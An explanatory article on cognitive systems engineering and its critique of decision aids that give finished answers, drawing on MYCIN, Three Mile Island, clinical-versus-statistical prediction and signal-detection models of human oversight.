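# Cognitive systems engineering and its critique of decision aids that hand people a finished answer

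## Expert systems and the founding of cognitive systems engineering

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of people and machines working together as one system that pursues goals. It took shape in the early 1980s, largely among psychologists and engineers who worked on nuclear power plants, and has since spread to aviation, medicine, military operations and space flight. Its researchers watch how operators, pilots and doctors notice trouble, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. They use what they learn to design displays, alarms, automation and decision aids, the last of which are tools that help a person choose what to do.

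David Woods, Erik Hollnagel, Gary Klein and others in cognitive systems engineering have long argued that a machine that hands people a finished answer can serve them badly even if its answers are usually right. The objection arose when artificial intelligence had begun to produce programs that gave specialist advice on narrow problems, and companies were pushing to sell them.

### A consultation with MYCIN

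These programs were expert systems, which reason from rules or other knowledge that their builders take from human experts. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) listed the jobs that such programs might do: interpreting data, diagnosing faults and diseases, monitoring, prediction, planning and design. Most expert systems at the time were experiments.

One of the best-known expert systems was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Its makers explain in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* that it had two main parts, a store of knowledge and a mechanism for drawing inferences from it. The knowledge consisted of about 500 rules. Van Melle gives a typical one in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test),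 rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

MYCIN worked backwards through these rules. It started from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and retrieved every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal. It then checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a fact the program did not yet have, it looked for other rules that might supply the fact, and if those failed, it asked the doctor. The order of the questions therefore followed the program's search rather than the doctor's train of thought.

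The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the result. The patient was a real 34-year-old man, but his doctors at Stanford did not use the program to treat him. MYCIN prompts the user for the patient's age, sex and race, and then for laboratory cultures. The user enters a sample of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, in which nobody has yet seen an organism. MYCIN then prompts the user for headaches and abnormal neurological signs. The user reports both, and the program assigns the culture to meningitis. About twenty questions follow, on chest X-rays, rashes, salivary glands, surgery, crowded housing and alcohol.

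The user types "WHY" instead of answering MYCIN's question 35, which is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. The rule covers patients more than ten days old who have bacterial meningitis, no history of neurosurgery and no visible organism in the sample. If such a patient caught the infection in hospital, the rule suggests *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.75, and several other bacteria with lower certainty. The user answers yes. A few questions later MYCIN lists four bacteria that treatment should cover, all inferred from the clinical picture alone. It then prompts the user for allergies, kidney function and weight. After 43 questions it recommends ampicillin, 3.5 grams every four hours, and gentamicin, 119 milligrams every eight hours, both calculated for a body weight of 70 kilograms.

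An oracle-style aid is a decision aid that asks the user for data and returns a finished answer for the user to accept or reject. Woods criticized a hypothetical computer consultant of this kind in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985. The term "oracle-style" echoes the "Greek Oracle", a label that critics of medical programs later made popular.

MYCIN gave users more control than the definition suggests. They could ask how the program had reached a conclusion, rule out ampicillin and get a second recommendation, or enter a different treatment and have the program compare it with its own. They could also change earlier answers, though the instructions advised against this because the program then had to restart its analysis of the patient. But doctors entered their own plan for the patient, if at all, only after the program had finished.

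According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the Stanford group first had in mind a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn of inappropriate ones. Such a program would have had to draw data from three separate hospital computers. It would also have needed to be an expert on choosing antibiotics before it could criticise a doctor's choice. Once the group saw this, a consultant program that questioned a doctor at a terminal seemed easier to build, because the doctor would enter the data and the group would not have to link the computers.

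### Control rooms, cockpits and Three Mile Island

Doctors could choose whether to use a program like MYCIN, and most did not. Reactor operators and pilots had no such choice, because automatic controls already did much of their work. Woods described their jobs as shifting from the perceptual and motor skills of manual control to mental skills such as monitoring, planning and managing faults. Autopilots and flight computers changed pilots' work in the same way. In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry published a paper on the promises and problems of flight-deck automation, and Woods pointed to such work as a starting point for anyone who wanted to automate decisions too.

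The Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen noticed early that the new job would include handling problems the automation was not designed for. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, observed that the designer of an automatic control system cannot foresee every condition that will arise in a plant, and sometimes has to rely on an intelligent operator to identify what has gone wrong and correct it. The operator then has to work from whatever the instruments show.

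On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island traced the operators' confusion partly to a control panel light that showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed.

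An emergency system came on automatically and pumped in water. The operators believed that the cooling system was filling up completely, which their training had taught them to avoid, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was then uncovered for long periods. The Commission found that the core would not have been severely damaged, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

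That finding can be read as a reason to keep people away from the controls, and other investigations did name "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' action had turned an incident into an accident, but it did not think this explained much. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, warnings from earlier incidents that never reached the operators, and a control room that might be adequate for normal running but was "seriously deficient under accident conditions". For example, the panel displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature but did not directly show that, at those readings, the water was turning into steam. The operators had to infer this themselves while the alarms sounded.

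The Three Mile Island accident turned a specialists' question into an international research effort. By December 1979, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues had completed a study of the control room for the US nuclear regulator's inquiry, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. Woods and Hollnagel later called the accident a "fundamental surprise" in *Anomaly Response*. A National Academies panel used the same term to mean the sudden discovery that one's beliefs do not fit reality, as opposed to a surprise about a particular situation. In this case, the mistaken belief was that safety lay in the equipment.

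In *Discovering Patterns Joint Cognitive Systems Work*, Woods and Hollnagel recall a team that observed crews handling simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator in the year after the accident. One operator kept walking over to the reactor displays, and the observers could not tell what had prompted him. When they asked, the operators gave only vague answers. Skill of this kind is hard to write down as rules, and a designer who does not know it exists may remove whatever it depends on.

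Engineers were meanwhile starting to replace the old dials and lamps with computers, hoping to support operators better. A computer that collects a plant's data can show people its state more clearly. It can also diagnose the fault and recommend a remedy, as MYCIN did for infections. Designers had to decide which they wanted, and existing research on people and machines offered little help.

### "New wine in new bottles"

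Hollnagel and Woods wrote their response in the second half of 1981, issued it as a report in February 1982 and published it in a journal in 1983 as *Cognitive systems engineering: new wine in new bottles*. Rayo, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part I*, treat it as arguably the beginning of the field. Hollnagel and Woods argued that traditional studies of people and machines worked mainly on the physical and physiological level, such as whether an operator can reach a switch or read a dial. They said these studies also broke the combination of person and machine into components, as one might a mechanism. They proposed describing the combination by its cognitive functions instead.

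Their central term is the cognitive system, whose definition the psychologist John Flach quotes at length in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*. A cognitive system acts intelligently, meaning that it pursues goals, manipulates symbols and uses rules of thumb about the world for guidance. It adapts, can look at a problem in more than one way, and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. It is therefore both "data driven", responding to incoming signals, and "concept driven", with its expectations and plans determining which signals it looks for.

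Hollnagel and Woods then applied the definition. They held that people are obviously cognitive systems and that machines are "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems. That qualification suits MYCIN, which pursued goals by rules of thumb but could represent a patient only in the terms its rules supplied. Their original contribution was to say that the person and the machine as a whole are "definitely" a cognitive system. A joint cognitive system is the human and the machine treated as the unit whose performance counts. Hollnagel and Woods argued that engineers should design this unit, rather than design a machine and later fit a user to it.

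One reason is that every design contains assumptions about the person who will use it, whether or not the designer has thought about them. Hollnagel and Woods called these assumptions the machine's "image of the operator", a counterpart to the operator's mental model of the machine, which researchers already accepted. The valve light at Three Mile Island suited an operator who would remember, amid a hundred alarms, that the light showed the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's actual position. The designer's task is to make the image match how real users think, as well as how far they can reach.

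The field's name has caused some confusion on this point. Flach reports Hollnagel's remark that it can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. The founders meant the second. Under the first reading, an engineer can still treat the human as one more component, with memory and attention added to the list of properties.

Counting MYCIN's correct prescriptions tests the machine, whereas a test of the joint system would measure how well patients fare when a doctor and the program treat them together. Nothing in the definition of a joint system rules out an oracle-style aid doing well on such a test. Woods went further in 1985, when he argued that computers should support people as they work towards their own decision, and that a machine which only supplies or proposes solutions falls short of this. That conclusion needs evidence about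 what people do when a machine hands them an answer.

The definition also changed. In their 2005 book on joint cognitive systems, Hollnagel and Woods dropped symbols from the definition and called a system cognitive if it can modify its behaviour in the light of experience so as to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", that is, to keep order against the drift towards disorder. This much broader definition covers whole organisations, as well as machines that learn without anything resembling MYCIN's rules.

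### Woods, Hollnagel and Klein

David Woods took his doctorate at Purdue University and was working at the research centre of Westinghouse, a maker of nuclear reactors, when he wrote the 1985 article. He later taught at Ohio State University, where he is now professor emeritus. According to the university's biography, he investigated accidents in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and space operations, and developed resilience engineering after several accidents at NASA. Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working when events go beyond what their designers planned for.

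Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, also began his career in nuclear power. He wrote *Notes on human performance analysis* (1981) with Pedersen and Rasmussen at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and a report that Goodstein edited in 1985, *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems*, lists him at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) still object to the older view of humans as parts of a work system, which they trace back at least to Newton and to La Mettrie's *Man a Machine* (1747).

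Gary Klein, an American psychologist, reached similar conclusions by studying how experienced people decide under pressure. His best-known work, from 1986, concerns fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. In his recognition-primed decision model, experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar kind, think of a course of action that usually works in such cases, and imagine carrying it out before acting, without weighing it against alternatives. This made him doubt aids that compare options for the user, because they support a step that experts mostly skip and neglect the one on which their skill depends, which is sizing up the situation.

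## The case for machines that give the answer

Klein's fire commanders were skilled, and an aid that interfered with that skill could only have harmed them. The builders of answer-giving machines were designing for a different user, such as a doctor with little experience of the disease at hand and no specialist to ask. Specialists are scarce and busy, and even they overlook findings, forget rare diseases and may judge the same case differently on different days. If a program is right more often than the person who would otherwise decide, the patient is better off with the program's answer.

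### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

This argument needs a machine that is right more often, and MYCIN's builders tried to find out whether they had one. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes their first two studies, both on infections of the blood. Five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases, and later ten specialists, half of them from other centres, reviewed another 15. Both groups approved of about 75% of the advice, but the figure was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a different and perhaps stricter standard than they would a colleague. It was also unclear how much of a human expert's advice they would have approved of.

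A third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. It used the records of ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked had picked them as hard cases, and they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford received a summary of each case up to the point of treatment. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment that the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

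Eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on meningitis then judged the 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that a computer had produced some of them. For each case, each judge wrote a recommendation, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two marks counted as "acceptable".

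| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which a majority of the judges (five or more of the eight) approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
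| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The doctors who treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they did it by prescribing more. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, though one or none would have been enough in six of them.

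The result is good, though less decisive than the ranking suggests. MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed among themselves, as expected in a group ranging from a student to professors, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the best of them. The judges also disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, but the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The safest reading is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, which would be an improvement for a doctor who is not a specialist.

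No doctor used MYCIN in this study. The program worked from summaries that people had prepared, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record. The judges rated prescriptions on paper, and nobody measured whether patients would have done better. Yu and colleagues wrote that the program's acceptability to doctors, its effect on patient care, its cost and its legal implications remained open questions.

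### Clinical and statistical prediction

MYCIN was a single program for one area of medicine. Broader evidence comes from psychologists, who had been comparing experts with formulas since well before the first expert systems. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction or a diagnosis. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. The mechanical or statistical method combines the information using a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Both methods can use the same information, including an interviewer's impressions.

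Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies, most of them of clinical psychologists forecasting outcomes such as success at college or violent behaviour. Simple statistical formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. That summary comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Gary Klein wrote with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his research on errors of intuitive judgment. Meehl attributed the clinicians' poor performance partly to systematic mistakes, such as ignoring how common an outcome is in general.

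In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which means using a formula, was on average about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Kahneman and Klein report that 63 of the studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 65 showed no difference. The formula's larger advantages included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts and job turnover.

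An average gain of 10% is modest, and in almost half of the studies the formula only matched the experts. But the formula's supporters usually consider a tie good enough, because an equation costs little to run and treats like cases alike. In personal lending, formulas have largely replaced loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein regard the decisions as fairer, faster and cheaper as a result. Experts did better in only 8 of the 136 studies, so anyone who wants them to decide such questions needs to justify that choice.

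### Why adjusting a good formula can make it worse

A study that Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 gives a reason to doubt that letting an expert correct the formula's answer is a useful compromise. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a pool of 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. He then estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, which yielded 29 formulas, each imitating one clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

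The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation for the formulas' better performance, that human judgment is noisy. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A clinician's judgment can be written as M + d, where M is the output of the formula that imitates the clinician and d is whatever the clinician added or took away in the particular case. Any special insight into the patient is in d, but so are lapses and the effects of passing moods. M alone did better than M + d, so the noise outweighed the insight. An expert who corrects a formula case by case is also adding d.

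Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in 20. If the doctor picks those 20 cases no better than at random, the formula was right in about 16 of them. Overruling it turns those 16 right answers wrong and the other 4 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 68%. If the formula's accuracy is *p*, the doctor overrules a share *r* of the cases, and the formula was wrong in a share *q* of those, accuracy becomes *p* + *r*(2*q* − 1). The doctor improves accuracy only if *q* is more than one half. The doctor therefore has to find cases in which the formula is more likely to be wrong than right, not just less reliable than usual, and the better the formula, the fewer of these there are.

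A person should sometimes overrule a formula. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts a man's trips to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The danger is that people will also overrule formulas on weaker grounds. This argument is still an inference from how people judge alone, since Goldberg's clinicians were not correcting a formula. A person who has information that the formula lacks, and uses it sparingly, can improve on it.

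Goldberg's result also suggests how MYCIN could outscore specialists even though its rules came from specialists. Yu and colleagues credited the program's detailed, up-to-date knowledge and its thoroughness in systematically checking the risk factors for each kind of meningitis. Prescribers in the study missed a treatable organism seven times, five of them in a patient with tuberculous meningitis. A person can easily overlook one clue to that disease, a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission.

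### Acceptance as a separate problem

Good advice from a program doesn't help patients if doctors don't use it. Edward Shortliffe, whose doctoral dissertation grew out of MYCIN, titled a 1982 editorial "Good Advice is Not Enough". He and his colleagues treated the quality of the advice and doctors' willingness to use it as separate questions, to be answered in that order. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps in building an expert system, with a formal test of performance fourth and a test of acceptability to users fifth. This order is sound experimental practice, because if doctors reject a program of unknown quality, nobody can tell whether they object to the advice or to having to use a keyboard. Once the advice has passed its own test, the builders can look for other reasons that doctors reject the program.

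MYCIN never reached the fifth step. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's builders did not run a clinical trial because they expected doctors to reject the program for "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also content with how they already chose antibiotics. None of these obstacles affected whether MYCIN picked the right drug, so it was reasonable to treat them as a different kind of problem.

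The group's next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. The designers began by studying how information moved around the clinic. Doctors used the program in place of a paper form they would otherwise have had to fill in, which took five to seven minutes. They could enter data in any order and change the treatment ONCOCIN recommended.

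A survey by the same group makes the separation look less clear. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe questioned 146 doctors, 85 of whom had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The doctors rated possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis second lowest, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate. That objection is about how the doctor and the program reach a decision together, so a faster terminal would not resolve it. Woods went further, arguing that when people refuse to use such systems, the reason is very often a bad fit between person and machine. He may be right about many systems, but an hour at a slow terminal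 is enough to explain why doctors didn't use MYCIN.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Klein had studied commanders whose first idea usually worked, while Meehl had studied clinicians whose predictions were less accurate than those of simple equations. Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to reconcile these findings. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their account, which they take from Herbert Simon, skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the expert has stored in memory. Such intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

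Burning buildings probably show signs before they collapse, and fire commanders see many fires. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how, but when researchers took them through particular incidents, they described the cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. Stock prices offer no such cues, because any useful public information is already in the price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt the tongues of patients on his ward to check his predictions about who would develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

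A feeling of confidence cannot replace these conditions. Kahneman and Klein agree that people cannot reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their unskilled ones, and that a professional may be expert at some tasks but not at others that look similar. Someone who overrules a machine because of a hunch may therefore be relying on an unskilled intuition without knowing it.

Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas do best at the two extremes of predictability. When cues are weak, a formula can detect them and apply them consistently. When the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains at airports, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein class medicine as fairly regular, so doctors can develop real expertise. But a doctor who seldom sees meningitis has had little chance to develop expertise in it, and the case for a finished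 answer is strongest there. The case is weaker for a specialist, who may have noticed something that is not in the rules.

Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for using formulas: the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and little risk that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. MYCIN soon failed the last condition. Its builders stopped active work on it in late 1978, and over the next five years new antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections while the program's knowledge stayed the same. Because circumstances can change, Kahneman and Klein both want a person to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, though they differ in how much they like algorithms. They add that this is difficult because people tend to become passive and less watchful once an algorithm takes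 over.

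## The objection that the human becomes a data gatherer and a filter

A person who supervises an algorithm needs time, information and skill, and the design of the machine affects all three. Woods analyzed the supervisor's job in *Cognitive Technologies*, the article about a hypothetical computer consultant. It appeared in *AI Magazine*, volume 6, number 4, dated 1985, though later writers often cite it as 1986.

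The consultant in the article is an oracle-style aid that may justify its answer if the user asks. Builders judge such programs by whether the solutions are usually correct, and Woods gave the blinded MYCIN study as an example. He left readers to decide how closely real systems fitted the description.

The program cannot examine a patient or carry out a treatment, so its designers leave those tasks to the user. The user gathers data for the program, then filters its output by accepting the good answers and rejecting the bad ones. Woods objected that designers were using the person "as an interface between the machine and its environment" instead of fitting the machine to the person.

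### Control of the conversation

MYCIN presented the doctor with 43 questions in an order that suited its search. Woods held that such machine control can seriously harm both users and results. The studies he cited included one of work at video display screens and one of a steel-rolling mill. People in such jobs may spend whole shifts under a machine's control. A doctor who occasionally consults a program is much less subject to that control, so these studies are only suggestive evidence about expert systems.

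Woods also noted that two developers of a medical program, trying to win over reluctant users, proposed letting doctors report any facts they considered important, "even if they are not used internally". Entering these unused facts would give doctors more to type without changing the program's answer.

Reading the answer takes work too, because an imperfect program usually lists several diagnoses with a number for each. A less likely disease may need treatment before the top diagnosis if it kills quickly. The numbers can also mislead. If a program rates three diagnoses 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, most readers will think the first two are close and the third is far behind. According to Woods, the methods behind such numbers usually justified only the ranking, not the sizes of the gaps.

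### The double bind

Suppose a doctor disagrees with a program that is right nine times out of ten. If the patient dies, she will be responsible even if she followed the program, and if she overruled it, she will also have to explain why. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind, because the user must answer for the decision but has no practical power to overrule the machine that made it. He expected some users to reject everything the machine produced, finding or inventing reasons to think it unreliable. He expected others to stop deciding and accept whatever it produced, because the consequences of wrongly overruling it would be too serious for them.

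Referring a patient to a human specialist generally avoids this problem, because the specialist takes over both the authority and the responsibility. A machine leaves the responsibility with its user, and sometimes the hardest part of the work too. Woods quoted an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits. The engineer must either let it do the whole job or do it all himself. If the program leaves five wires unconnected, he is supposed to fix them, but he does not know why it put anything where it did, so he must rethink the problem from the beginning.

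The bind is worst when users can only accept or reject an answer. Doctors using ONCOCIN could change the treatment it recommended, so they could disagree with part of an answer. Woods cited earlier reports of the bind with simpler decision aids and in automated industry, but gave no figures for how often it happens.

Giving people the formal right to overrule a system is also easier than making it practical for them to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the opportunity, capabilities and resources that people need to stop, override or modify a system. A doctor with an override button but only four minutes per patient has the opportunity, and perhaps the capability, but not enough time.

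### Filtering and the skill it requires

Even a user with full authority has to know when to use it. Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people can tell a machine's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. A user might notice that an output looks odd for this type of problem, or remember that the machine usually fails in this situation. Builders of expert systems already relied on such judgments when they had specialists spot and correct a program's mistakes during development. But a doctor on a ward doesn't have the program's builders at hand, as those specialists did.

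Filtering the machine's answers seems to require some expertise, and people acquire expertise largely by solving problems themselves. If the machine solves the problems, its users may lose the skill they need to check it. Woods compared this with automated control, where operators may lose the manual skill they need when the automation breaks down. He raised this as a question and had no measurements of skill loss among users of expert systems.

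A program that explained its reasoning well could slow the loss by teaching its users. Woods had met commercial developers who saw this as a drawback. Some worried that competitors could copy a program by collecting enough of the rules it printed. Makers of diagnostic programs sometimes feared that users who learned too much would leave and compete with the company.

### Redundant and diverse partners

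A person can filter the machine's answers by solving the problem independently and comparing results. Woods called this a redundant design and contrasted it with a diverse one, borrowing the terms from equipment reliability. Two identical pumps protect a plant against a random breakdown, but a flaw they share can stop both. In a diverse design, the partners know different things, so they are less likely to fail together.

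Woods listed overusing redundant designs as one of the mistakes to avoid, but allowed that redundancy may be right when the problem is human inconsistency or memory lapses. That is a large concession, because inconsistency seems to have made Goldberg's clinicians much less accurate.

Recent evidence is more favourable to redundancy than Woods was. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. They compared the standard arrangement, in which a person receives the AI's answer and makes the final decision, with one in which the person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

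They calculated this from recorded judgments and did not test the procedure in practice. The procedure would also need the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and part of the gain may come from that extra judgment. Still, the result supports Woods's doubts about accept-or-reject advice, but it also supports a remedy he distrusted.

### Good and bad advisers

Woods warned that a designer who builds a machine to diagnose because people do it badly, without first asking why, may be solving the wrong problem, which management theorists call an error of the third kind. People may diagnose badly because they settle on an explanation too early, fail to consider what would have happened otherwise, or miss the data that matter. A machine that announces its own answer might narrow their search and lead them to settle even earlier. Woods raised this as a question and had no experiment to answer it.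 He accepted that an automated decision system is a reasonable choice if the problem is a dangerous workplace.

His evidence about advice came from two 1980 papers by Alty and Coombs, who had recorded conversations between computer users and advisers at universities and asked the participants about them. In the unsatisfactory conversations, the adviser kept control, asking for particular facts, thinking them over and giving a solution while explaining little about how they had reached it. This usually solved a problem, but often not the user's underlying one. For example, a user whose program keeps running out of memory might be given more memory when the calculation itself was badly organised.

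The more successful conversations were between an experienced computer user with their own task to finish and a specialist in the local system. They shared control while they worked out which facts mattered and what the problem was, and each had to step outside their own field. Woods thought the unsatisfactory advisers closely resembled the hypothetical consultant. He concluded that a good adviser helps people form a plan and find its faults by answering questions such as what a step would do, what side effects it would have and what has to be in place first.

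The comparison can't show whether experience or shared control led to the better result, because the users in the successful conversations had both. A novice might not be able to share control at all. The comparison also fits some decisions better than others. People often bring a computer adviser a vague complaint, whereas a doctor who wants to know which drug to give for meningitis has already defined most of the problem.

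### Two decision makers in series

Woods had also studied filtering mathematically, with the psychologist Robert Sorkin. Their paper *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) modelled an automated monitor that alerts a person when something seems wrong in a factory, an aircraft or a power plant. The person can then examine the data and confirm or dismiss the alarm.

Their model uses signal detection theory, which separates two properties of a fault detector, human or machine. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a fault from normal running. The criterion is how much evidence the detector requires before it reports a fault. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual formula for sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of faults detected, *F* is the share of normal readings that set off a false alarm, and *z* converts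 each share into a distance on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A detector that catches 84% of faults and gives false alarms on 16% of normal readings has a sensitivity of about 2. If it starts to require more evidence, both percentages fall but its sensitivity stays the same.

Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the person and the monitor together. To see why, take an invented case in which 100 of 10,000 readings come from real faults and the monitor can run at either of two settings.

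| Setting | Faults detected | False alarms | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (95% of faults, 10% of normal readings) | 95 | 990 | 1,085 | 9% |
| Strict (73% of faults, 1% of normal readings) | 73 | 99 | 172 | 42% |

The lenient setting misses only 5 faults and the strict one misses 27. But an operator who has time to check only 200 alarms, picked at random, will see about 18 real faults with the lenient setting and all 73 that it flags with the strict one. The best setting therefore depends on how many alarms the operator has time to check.

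Woods drew the broader conclusion from this work, and from a related model by Robinson and Sorkin, that the machine's output is more useful as evidence for the person to weigh than as a solution to accept or reject. In the example, the odds against a fault are 99 to 1 before any alarm. An alarm at the lenient setting shortens them to about 10 to 1, and one at the strict setting to about 1.4 to 1. An operator who wants to be right as often as possible should confirm the fault only if the data, considered separately from the alarm, favour a fault strongly enough to overcome those odds. The word "fault" on the panel should therefore count for much more when it comes from the strict monitor.

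Another calculation shows how much combining two sources of evidence can improve accuracy. Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 1.5 and the person 1.0. If their errors are independent and the person weights each source properly, the combined sensitivity is the square root of 1.5² + 1.0², which is √3.25, or about 1.8. If faults and normal cases are equally common and neither the machine nor the person is biased towards one answer, the machine alone is right 77% of the time, the person alone 69%, and the two together 82%.

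That figure is a best case. It assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and that the machine reports how strong its evidence is, not just yes or no. It also depends heavily on the person's and the machine's errors being independent, whereas Sorkin and Woods assumed that the two sources of information partly overlapped. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined sensitivity in this example drops to about 1.53, barely better than the machine alone. At Three Mile Island, a program that relied on the same signal as the panel light might have reported the valve's position wrongly too, and so seemed to confirm the operators' mistake. Bartlett and McCarley also found that people with an aid that was right 93% of the time performed well below the level that optimal weighting would have given them.

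Researchers still use this approach. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

### When filtering improves on the machine

Woods wanted the person and the machine together to do better than either could alone, a result researchers now call complementarity. He predicted that a person working with the hypothetical consultant would probably do no better than the machine alone and might do worse.

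Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that the user rejects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the user rejects. After rejecting an answer, the user solves the problem without the machine and is right with probability *a*. The pair is right when the user accepts a correct answer, or rejects any answer and then finds the correct one. Its accuracy is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*) + *pfa* + (1 − *p*)*ha*, which equals *p* + (1 − *p*)*ha* − *pf*(1 − *a*).

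The pair beats the machine alone only if (1 − *p*)*ha* is greater than *pf*(1 − *a*), which means the user must correct more errors than they introduce.

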